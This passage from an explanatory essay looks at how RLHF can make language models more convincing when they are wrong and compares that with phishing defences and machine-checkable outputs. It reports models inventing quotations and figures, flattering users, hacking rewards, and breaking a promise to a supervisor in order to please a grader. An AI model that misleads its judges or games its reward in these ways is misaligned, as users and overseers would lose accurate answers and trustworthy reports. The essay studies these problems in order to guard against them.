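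The study had a reading task and a programming task. In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 3,700 words, choosing one of two possible answers and arguing for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. A correct program had to pass every test, with 34 tests on average.

Paying people to score every answer during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used automatic rewards. One reward model for the reading task imitated people who had judged similar arguments, and another was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. People in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. The automatic reward also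 matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another's (correlations of 0.59 versus 0.63).

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each reading question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told them whether an answer came from a model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
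|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitating earlier judges | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it raised the false approval rate. When the reward imitated earlier judges, the rate rose by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions. On programming, it rose by 18.3 points. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

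The 58.5% is worse than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time. Training the model on those verdicts would have pushed it toward wrong answers.

The judges kept paying attention, whereas people approving an agent's commands seem to stop. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after RLHF. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after RLHF, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

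The judges had only three minutes, though, and someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of a typical passage in that time. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the judges' skill, so we can't tell from their study how an expert with an hour would have done.

### How the wrong answers misled people

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the inventions were more convincing afterward. Before RLHF, they were sometimes nonsense or unrelated to its answer. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with a long made-up quotation full of economic figures. A judge agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which could fool even a judge who looked them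 up.

The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by supporting answer A and end by supporting B, so judges could reject it without knowing the passage. Afterward, arguments more often supported one answer throughout, and their mistakes about cause and effect were harder to see.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer small named functions and more tangled loops and conditions. Judges who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on three to five tests of their own. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of these tests, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the judges wrote, although it passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%. The trained model also made fewer of the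 mistakes that judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

These outputs had few visible flaws and fit what the reader expected, like the phishing emails that fool the most people. A tool for detecting deception inside the model did little better than guessing on them, although it had almost perfectly recognized bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it (an AUC of 0.993).

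### A dispute about the training setup

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a critique there in 2026, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They argue that much of the reported effect may come from faults in the code.

The reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the trained model's argument, but not the story. They could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. The model in training received only the opening of the story, at most 482 tokens. The critics had GPT-4o compare the shortened stories with the full ones, and it rated about 87% of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer. Without that information, a model can only guess and then defend its guess. When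 the critics repeated the training, their models did almost exactly that, choosing the same letter about 98% of the time whatever the question.

The programming task had milder faults. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read. The critics did no retraining for this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

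Chandna and colleagues then fixed one setup, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, RLHF raised the model's accuracy above 70%, compared with around 50% in the original setup.

Another of the critics' runs complicates the explanation. It used the new model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, but it didn't fall during training as it had when they reran the original code. The critics infer that the model had stopped reward hacking, or raising its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. But a model whose answers stay at chance while its arguments score better could still be getting more persuasive. Only human judges could settle that, and the critics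 did not rerun the human study.

They also agree that optimizing for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had already coauthored the experiment in which models learned to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who were vulnerable. But they argue that the study they criticize shows little about how strong that incentive is when a developer trains on paid annotators' feedback in the ordinary way.

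Chandna and colleagues printed their critique with a reply from the original team, which said that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. Real judges can't check a long article in the time they have, so the reward model had no article to check either. The team still describes the deception of human judges as unintended, because it never asked a model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. It added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, though it agreed that the largest AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this.

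This defense is reasonable for a reward model that can't check the story but weaker for a model that can't read it, since developers have every reason to show a model the text it must answer questions about. The paper also called its training method standard without mentioning that the stories were missing, so readers couldn't judge the defense for themselves.

Nobody disputes that people approved more wrong answers after training. On the reading task, however, this shows something narrower than the paper's title suggests, because if neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth, training can only improve how convincing the answers are. This is consistent with another result in the original paper. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness, models got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Training may resemble the faulty setup on questions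 that nobody can check, but 24 points is probably far too high an estimate for ordinary questions.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also studied the effects of RLHF, but it measured misleading language instead of counting wrong verdicts. The four kinds it measured were empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of language also became more common on a benchmark called Marketplace.

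### Flattery and goblins in released models

Companies rarely publish experiments on their own products, but OpenAI has described two cases in which its training rewards went wrong. The better known is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for which OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

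OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch the sycophancy in a model update earlier. The automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

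So users' approval had helped to train the update and was then the reason to release it. If people like a model that agrees with them, both steps favor agreement, and the test can't reveal the problem that the training has caused. The expert testers were more useful because they were judging whether the model behaved as it should.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also defended the ratings as a signal, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model over problems such as deception, even when users seem to like it.

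The other case was harmless, but it shows more clearly how a quirk can spread from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76% of the datasets the company examined, this reward scored answers with creature words higher than other answers to the same problem.

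Answers given with the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained two-thirds of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as other answers. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy instructions. Some of the models' answers then became training examples, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples for GPT-5.5. The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and it mentioned goblins more often than the model before it.

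Staff could find this habit by searching for a word. If training had instead rewarded a slightly misleading way of presenting evidence, that habit could have spread in the same way, and staff could not have found it with a text search.

### When a judge's mistake becomes training data

When a rater approves a wrong answer, training automatically makes the next model more likely to give similar answers. Phishers can also learn from a hospital employee's click, but they have to notice what worked and write the next email.

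Suppose a model gives two kinds of wrong answer. Judges approve 10% of those with obvious flaws and 40% of those with hidden flaws. At the start, nine in ten wrong answers have obvious flaws, so of every 100 wrong answers, judges approve 9 with obvious flaws and 4 with hidden ones, a false approval rate of 13%.

If the developer trains the next model to copy only the approved answers, in the same proportions, 4 of every 13 wrong answers (31%) hide the flaw, up from 10%. Judges still approve each kind of wrong answer at the same rate as before, but their overall false approval rate rises to 19%. It reaches 29% after a second round of training and 36% after a third. The ratio of hidden flaws to plain ones quadruples each round, so the false approval rate approaches 40%, the level it would reach if every wrong answer hid its flaw.

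This doesn't mean the model is getting worse. The table adds correct answers to the example, assuming that they make up 600 of every 1,000 answers at the start and that judges approve 80% of them.

| Round of copying | Correct | Plainly wrong | Wrong with a hidden flaw | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 360 | 40 | 13% |
| 1 | 902 | 68 | 30 | 19% |
| 2 | 975 | 9 | 16 | 29% |
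| 3 | 991 | 1 | 8 | 36% |

Wrong answers fall from 400 to 9, and the number that judges approve falls from 52 to about 3. Most people would accept a higher false approval rate in exchange for so few approved errors. But d′ drops from about 2.0 to 1.2, so a developer who looked only at the judges' performance might blame the judges and send them for training.

The improvement depends on judges approving correct answers more often than well-disguised wrong ones. They may not do so when the question is hard or the truth is unwelcome. If they approved only 30% of the correct answers in this example, the share of wrong answers would fall from 40% to 22%, 16% and 15% in the first three rounds, because the plain errors would still disappear. It would then rise to 22% by the fifth round and more than half by the tenth, but a developer who stopped measuring after three rounds would think the training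 had worked.

Real training is less extreme than this. Most developers do not simply copy approved answers, and the penalty for moving away from the earlier model slows the process down. But the mathematics is similar. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study answers that agree with a user's false belief. If p is the share of such answers before training and the optimization is weak, that share changes by about

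β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where β is the strength of the optimization. With β at 0.5 and a reward gap of 1, a model that agrees 10% of the time would agree about 4.5 points more often. A model that agrees only 1% of the time would change by half a point. Training therefore amplifies a bias in the ratings most where the model was already undecided.

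Under stronger optimization, a few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can make a model more sycophantic, even if agreeing answers score worse on average. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising. That could work for sycophancy because researchers know to look for it, but developers can't penalize a flaw they haven't noticed.

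Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* that if each new model learns only from the outputs people chose from the previous one, the models eventually produce only what those people reward most. Their motivating example is image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and some of the enlarged pictures end up in datasets that can train later models. When people choose from a very large number of outputs, repeated rounds of this training have the same effect as RLHF with a weaker penalty for departing from the original model. After ten rounds, the penalty is a tenth as strong as after one round. Adding real data in every round limits how far the model can drift.

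Judges' preferences can also change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model people whose tastes move toward what a generative model shows them. With no outside data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over completely, and people come to prefer it. With enough outside data in each round, the system reaches the same end state wherever it starts. The study uses a mathematical model and experiments on small image and text generators, so it doesn't show how quickly real raters' standards change. But it gives developers a reason to compare current ratings with answers that experts checked before the raters got used to the model's style.

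### Models that learn what their grader wants

In the copying example, the model has no information about what judges like. Convincing errors survive because people approve them, much as misleading web pages survive an A/B test. A more capable model might work out what gets approved and aim for it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different stages of one training run. The grader in this research is an automatic process, not a person.

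Pleasing a grader and helping a user usually require the same behavior, so the researchers had to separate the two aims. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. For another copy, the researchers swapped the grader's and the leaders' preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on this information.

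The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers found the same pattern in a task where the model could falsify a report, and a similar but less consistent one in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks.

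Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one training run of one family of models, and that learning from the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. These versions also lacked the safety training that the released o3 had. When the researchers left out the grader and set the preferences of users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional EU law against one another, the late versions differed from the early ones much less than in the tests that included the grader, so the models had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

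Nobody has shown that models do the same with human raters. If they do, a model could adjust to its raters without their mistakes first accumulating over several rounds. It might only need to read a description of what they reward, such as the rating guidelines that companies sometimes publish.

### What happens to a cue once judges learn it

An obvious response to the reading study would be to teach judges the signs of a bad answer, such as a string of precise figures with no source. Suppose this sign appears in 80% of wrong answers with hidden flaws, and that trained judges approve only 10% of those instead of 40%. They still approve 40% of the wrong answers without the sign. At first, the training cuts the overall approval rate for wrong answers with hidden flaws from 40% to 16%.

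But if the next model again copies only approved answers, just half of its hidden flaws come with the cue, and the rate rises to 25%. It reaches 34% and 38% in the following two rounds. The judges still apply what they learned perfectly, but a smaller and smaller share of the flaws come with the cue. The course helped by removing many bad answers, but it doesn't leave the judges much better at catching the rest, and they may be more confident than before because they now know what to look for.

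Something like this may already have happened in the programming task. Judges first looked for certain common mistakes, then ran a few simple tests, and the training reward had favored programs that passed simple tests. After training, passing such tests was a much weaker sign that a program worked.

How long a cue stays useful depends on what the model must do to remove it. A model can drop an emotional tone or add a source to every figure without becoming more accurate. If judges look up the source and check that it contains the figure, the model can satisfy them only by reporting the figure correctly. This leaves it fewer ways to be wrong, though it could still choose a misleading figure, as the reading model did with real sentences from the passage.

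Developers could also keep some cues out of training. One group of judges would rate outputs to train the model, while a second group, taught to look for different cues, would only evaluate the result. The second group would then have a better chance of catching errors that training had made hard for the first group to notice. This advantage would shrink if developers released whichever model the second group liked best, because that group's approval would then shape the models too.

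## Phishing-resistant login and outputs that can be checked by machine

Phishers can get around a check that depends on warning signs by writing a better email. Security keys and passkeys instead check the website's address. A fake site can make its address look right to a person but not to a browser. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects to a phone. A passkey does the same job but is stored on a phone or computer, or in a password manager.

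When someone sets up either one for a website, the device creates a pair of linked numbers. It keeps one secret, the private key, and gives the website the other, the public key. The device can sign a message with the private key. The website can check the signature with the public key but can't use that key to create one.

### One login on the real site and one on a fake

W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for these logins, sets out the steps. When an employee opens the company's real login page, the site sends a challenge, a long random number, for the device to sign. The browser records the address the page came from, and the device looks for a key registered for that address. The employee touches the device or gives a fingerprint, and the device signs a message that covers the challenge and the address. The site then checks that the signature is valid, the challenge is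 the one it just sent, and the address is its own. Because each challenge is new, an attacker can't record a login and replay it later.

Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022) describes a phishing attack on the internet company in July 2022. At least 76 employees received text messages within a minute, linking to cloudflare-okta.com. The page looked identical to a real page from Okta, which provides Cloudflare's login system. The attackers had registered the address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it.

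The fake page asked for a username and password, sent them to the attackers immediately, and then asked for a one-time code. This would have worked at many companies, because the attackers could have entered the password on the real site and then the employee's code before it expired.

Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a fake login page, but the attackers couldn't log in because Cloudflare requires a security key. If the page had passed along a challenge from the real site, the browser would have recorded the address as cloudflare-okta.com, and no employee had a key registered for that address. If a faulty device had signed the challenge anyway, the real site would have rejected the message because it contained the wrong address. A fooled employee couldn't have read the signature out to the attackers, because it never appears on the screen. If Cloudflare had used passkeys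 instead of passwords, the employees would have had no password to type.

### Account takeovers at Google and Cloudflare

Google began requiring security keys for all its staff in early 2017. By July 2018 there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers" among its more than 85,000 employees, a spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity (2018). The claim does not cover takeovers that nobody noticed, and the report gives no figure for earlier years, when staff used one-time codes.

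Cloudflare had far fewer people under attack, but its case is better evidence that the key made the difference. Its logs recorded login attempts with the correct password that failed only because the attackers had no key, so the defense held even though employees had been fooled. Twilio announced a breach after a very similar attack at around the same time, but other differences between the two companies could explain the different outcomes.

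Google (2019) also studied its ordinary users for a year with researchers at New York University and the University of California, San Diego. According to Security Boulevard (2019), the study covered more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. A code sent by text message blocked 96% of bulk phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks. A prompt on the user's own device blocked 99% of bulk phishing and 90% of targeted attacks. Google found no cases of targeted phishing succeeding against users who relied only on security keys. These users had chosen their own protection, so they may have been unusually careful, but they may also have had more reason to expect an attack.

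A key should also keep protecting logins as phishing emails improve. Biometric Update's *Microsoft and Google push passkeys deeper into workplace authentication* cites Microsoft's figures that up to 54% of people click in phishing campaigns that use AI, compared with about 12% in traditional ones. The comparison sets a maximum against a typical value, so it probably exaggerates the difference. But if the attacker wants to steal a login, extra clicks don't help, because every signature the key makes on the fake site is for the wrong address. Training at UC San Diego Health, by contrast, made almost no difference to how many people fell for the most successful email.

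### What official guidance now asks for

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US digital identity guidelines revised in 2025, defines a phishing-resistant login as one that keeps secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. Passwords and one-time codes don't qualify, because a person can hand them to a fake site that passes them on.

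NIST also dropped prompts that asked people to compare a number on two screens and then press "approve". People could approve without comparing, and some attackers sent repeated requests until someone accepted one to make them stop. People now have to transfer the number from one device to the other, for example by typing it. That makes approving by reflex harder, though NIST still doesn't count the method as phishing-resistant, because a fake site could ask for the number too. Developers who approve an agent's commands without reading them have much the same problem, which NIST addressed for logins by changing the prompt instead of telling people to compare more carefully.

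Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises the public to use passkeys wherever a service supports them. Its *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) calls all the traditional combinations of passwords with codes or approvals "inherently phishable". Large organizations can also extend phishing-resistant login to staff who are hard to cover. *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the Department of Agriculture did this for staff without government smart cards.

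### What a key leaves open

A website that accepts a passkey often also accepts a password. An attacker can then use a fake page to claim that the passkey isn't working and ask for the password instead. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, counts 5 billion of them in use but finds that passwords remain common alongside them. Companies therefore need to remove weak login methods as well as add strong ones, as Microsoft's *World Passkey Day* (2026) argues.

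Sites can't easily remove every other way to log in, because people who lose their phones need a way back into their accounts. Attackers can try that way too, which is why the NCSC warns about password resets and account recovery, according to CSO Online's *Offer customers passkeys by default, UK’s NCSC tells enterprises* (2026). An attacker who gets in through a weaker route may be able to register their own key. W3C recommends that sites encourage people to register several keys, so that losing one doesn't lock them out.

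Some fraud needs no stolen login. An accountant who pays a fake invoice has logged in to the real bank and approved a real transfer. The page that targeted Cloudflare would also have downloaded remote-access software onto the victim's computer, although no employee got that far. W3C describes how a malicious page can lay its own buttons over a genuine site so that someone buys an item or transfers money without meaning to.

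A passkey also doesn't verify that a site is honest. If someone registers a passkey with a fraudulent shop, it will reliably log them in to that shop and no other. The person still has to choose the right site at registration, but doesn't have to recognize it again at every login.

Phishing-resistant login succeeds where training and warnings do little, because it doesn't depend on whether anybody recognizes the deception. Training tries to raise a person's d′, the ability to tell fake pages from real ones, and a warning often just makes the person more suspicious. A key works even for someone whose d′ is zero.

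### Proofs that software checks

An equivalent for AI outputs would need a fact that software can test and persuasive writing can't change. Mathematics comes closest. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or AI systems write definitions, a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, however confident the accompanying explanation sounds.

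Gonthier, Asperti and colleagues describe a well-known formal proof in *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* (2013). The theorem is a major result in group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and Feit and Thompson's 1963 proof is about 255 pages long. In 2012, after about six years of work, Gonthier's team finished a version that the proof assistant Coq can check. Mathematicians can know that a formal proof is valid without following each step or trusting whoever wrote it, human or AI.

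People who rely on a machine-checked proof still have to know what it proves. The software guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but people must decide whether that statement is the theorem they care about. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a familiar formula can have an unfamiliar meaning. A theorem can also be true only because nothing satisfies its assumptions. No number is both greater than 5 and less than 3, so the software will accept a proof of any claim about all such numbers.

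Experts can check definitions and a theorem much faster than hundreds of pages of proof. But if a developer rewards a model for getting proofs accepted and also lets it write the theorems, training will favor theorems that are easy to prove, including empty ones. People therefore need to decide on the definitions and theorem before the model starts, or at least examine them as skeptically as they would have examined the proof.

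### Code that has to pass tests

Software tests guarantee less than a proof. Each test runs the program on one input and checks the result against the expected one, so a program that passes 34 tests, the average number in Wen and colleagues' programming task, is known to work only on those 34 inputs. If a program fails on one input in 100 and the tests are a random sample of inputs, it has a 71% chance of passing all 34 tests and about a 5% chance of passing 300.

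A model trained with rewards for passing particular tests may learn to pass those tests and little else, which is roughly what happened in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Developers can make this harder by hiding some tests from the model and preventing it from editing the test files. For some programs, they can also prove that the code meets a written specification on every possible input.

Neither tests nor proofs show whether the specification is right. Suppose a hospital wants a program to list waiting patients by urgency. The staff who write the tests decide that patients without an urgency score should go after everyone else, in order of arrival. The program passes every test, but it puts an unconscious patient who has just arrived and has no score yet at the bottom of the list. Having an AI model write the tests may not help, since a model that misunderstands the request can make the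 same mistake in both the code and the tests.

People who judge tested code therefore have to ask which situations the tests don't cover and what would happen in them. This differs from reading the code for mistakes, and it depends more on knowing the hospital than on knowing how to program.

### Quotations matched against their source

Software can check some parts of ordinary prose, and quotations are the simplest example. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story. The judges couldn't read the story, but software marked which quotations matched it word for word. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw no debate. The improvement came from the debate and the quotation check together, so these figures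 don't show how much the check contributed.

Later that year, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on more kinds of task, using language models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text the judge could not. On tasks without a hidden text, such as mathematics questions, its results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. This fits the idea that judges benefit from a source to check claims against, but the debaters may also have helped just by passing on information the judge lacked.

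Checking a quotation by machine can confirm only that the words appear in the source. The check would have caught the long invented quotation about open-access journals that fooled one of Wen and colleagues' judges, but not the real sentences that a model learned, through the same kind of training, to pick in support of a wrong answer. A model could also quote "the drug reduced deaths" from a sentence that begins "We found no evidence that". In a debate, the opponent can quote the rest of the sentence, but someone reading a single chatbot's answer has to look it up. The reader must also decide whether the source is reliable and whether other passages in it support a different conclusion.

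A model can pass an exact-match check on its quotations only by quoting accurately, so the check will catch invented quotations just as well after ten rounds of training as after one. The model can't get around it by changing its style, as it can with many of the warning signs that a course might teach.

### Requests with no fact to check

The comparison with login has a serious weakness. At login, the genuine site's address is already set, and another address either matches it or doesn't. Much of what people want from AI has no such fact to check against. Software can't look up whether a company should enter a new market, whether someone should leave a job or which of two research projects is more promising. The result may take years to arrive, and even then it may not settle the question, because good advice can turn out badly and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

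An AI output can pass checks on each of its parts and still reach a bad conclusion. A memo that recommends buying a rival company could quote every contract accurately and add up every column correctly, yet leave out a lawsuit that would make the purchase a disaster. The checks might even do harm, because a green tick beside each citation could make the memo more convincing without improving its recommendation.

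Errors may also shift to areas the checks don't cover. Criminals who can't steal a login may send fake invoices instead. If software rejects every invented quotation, the wrong answers that still win approval will be those that quote real sources selectively, and training on that approval will make them more common. In research and strategy, software may be unable to check nearly everything that matters.

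Giving people less to judge can still help, because their attention is limited. Suppose a reader has an hour to check a report with 40 claims, or a minute and a half per claim. If software can check 30 of them, the reader has six minutes for each of the other ten, or can spend some of the hour looking for what the report leaves out, such as the lawsuit. The benefit depends on what the reader can do with the extra time. In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, dark patterns cut the benefit of taking longer by about half.

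Another advantage is that people can make some of their judgments before they see any output that could sway them. A team that writes a specification in advance can debate it, ask an expert about it and reuse it. But they have to make the decision at that point, and the people who wrote their own rules in Yan's experiment mostly postponed it by choosing "ask".

Software can also limit what an AI system does when nobody can check its reasoning. A company could let an agent recommend any payment but have the bank reject transfers to accounts that aren't on an approved list. Unlike the model review of commands in Claude Code's auto mode, this check doesn't require a person or a model to judge whether a particular action is justified. The bank would block a transfer to a fraudster's unlisted account however persuasive the agent's argument for it was. The agent could still recommend a foolish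 payment to an approved account, and a person would have to notice that.
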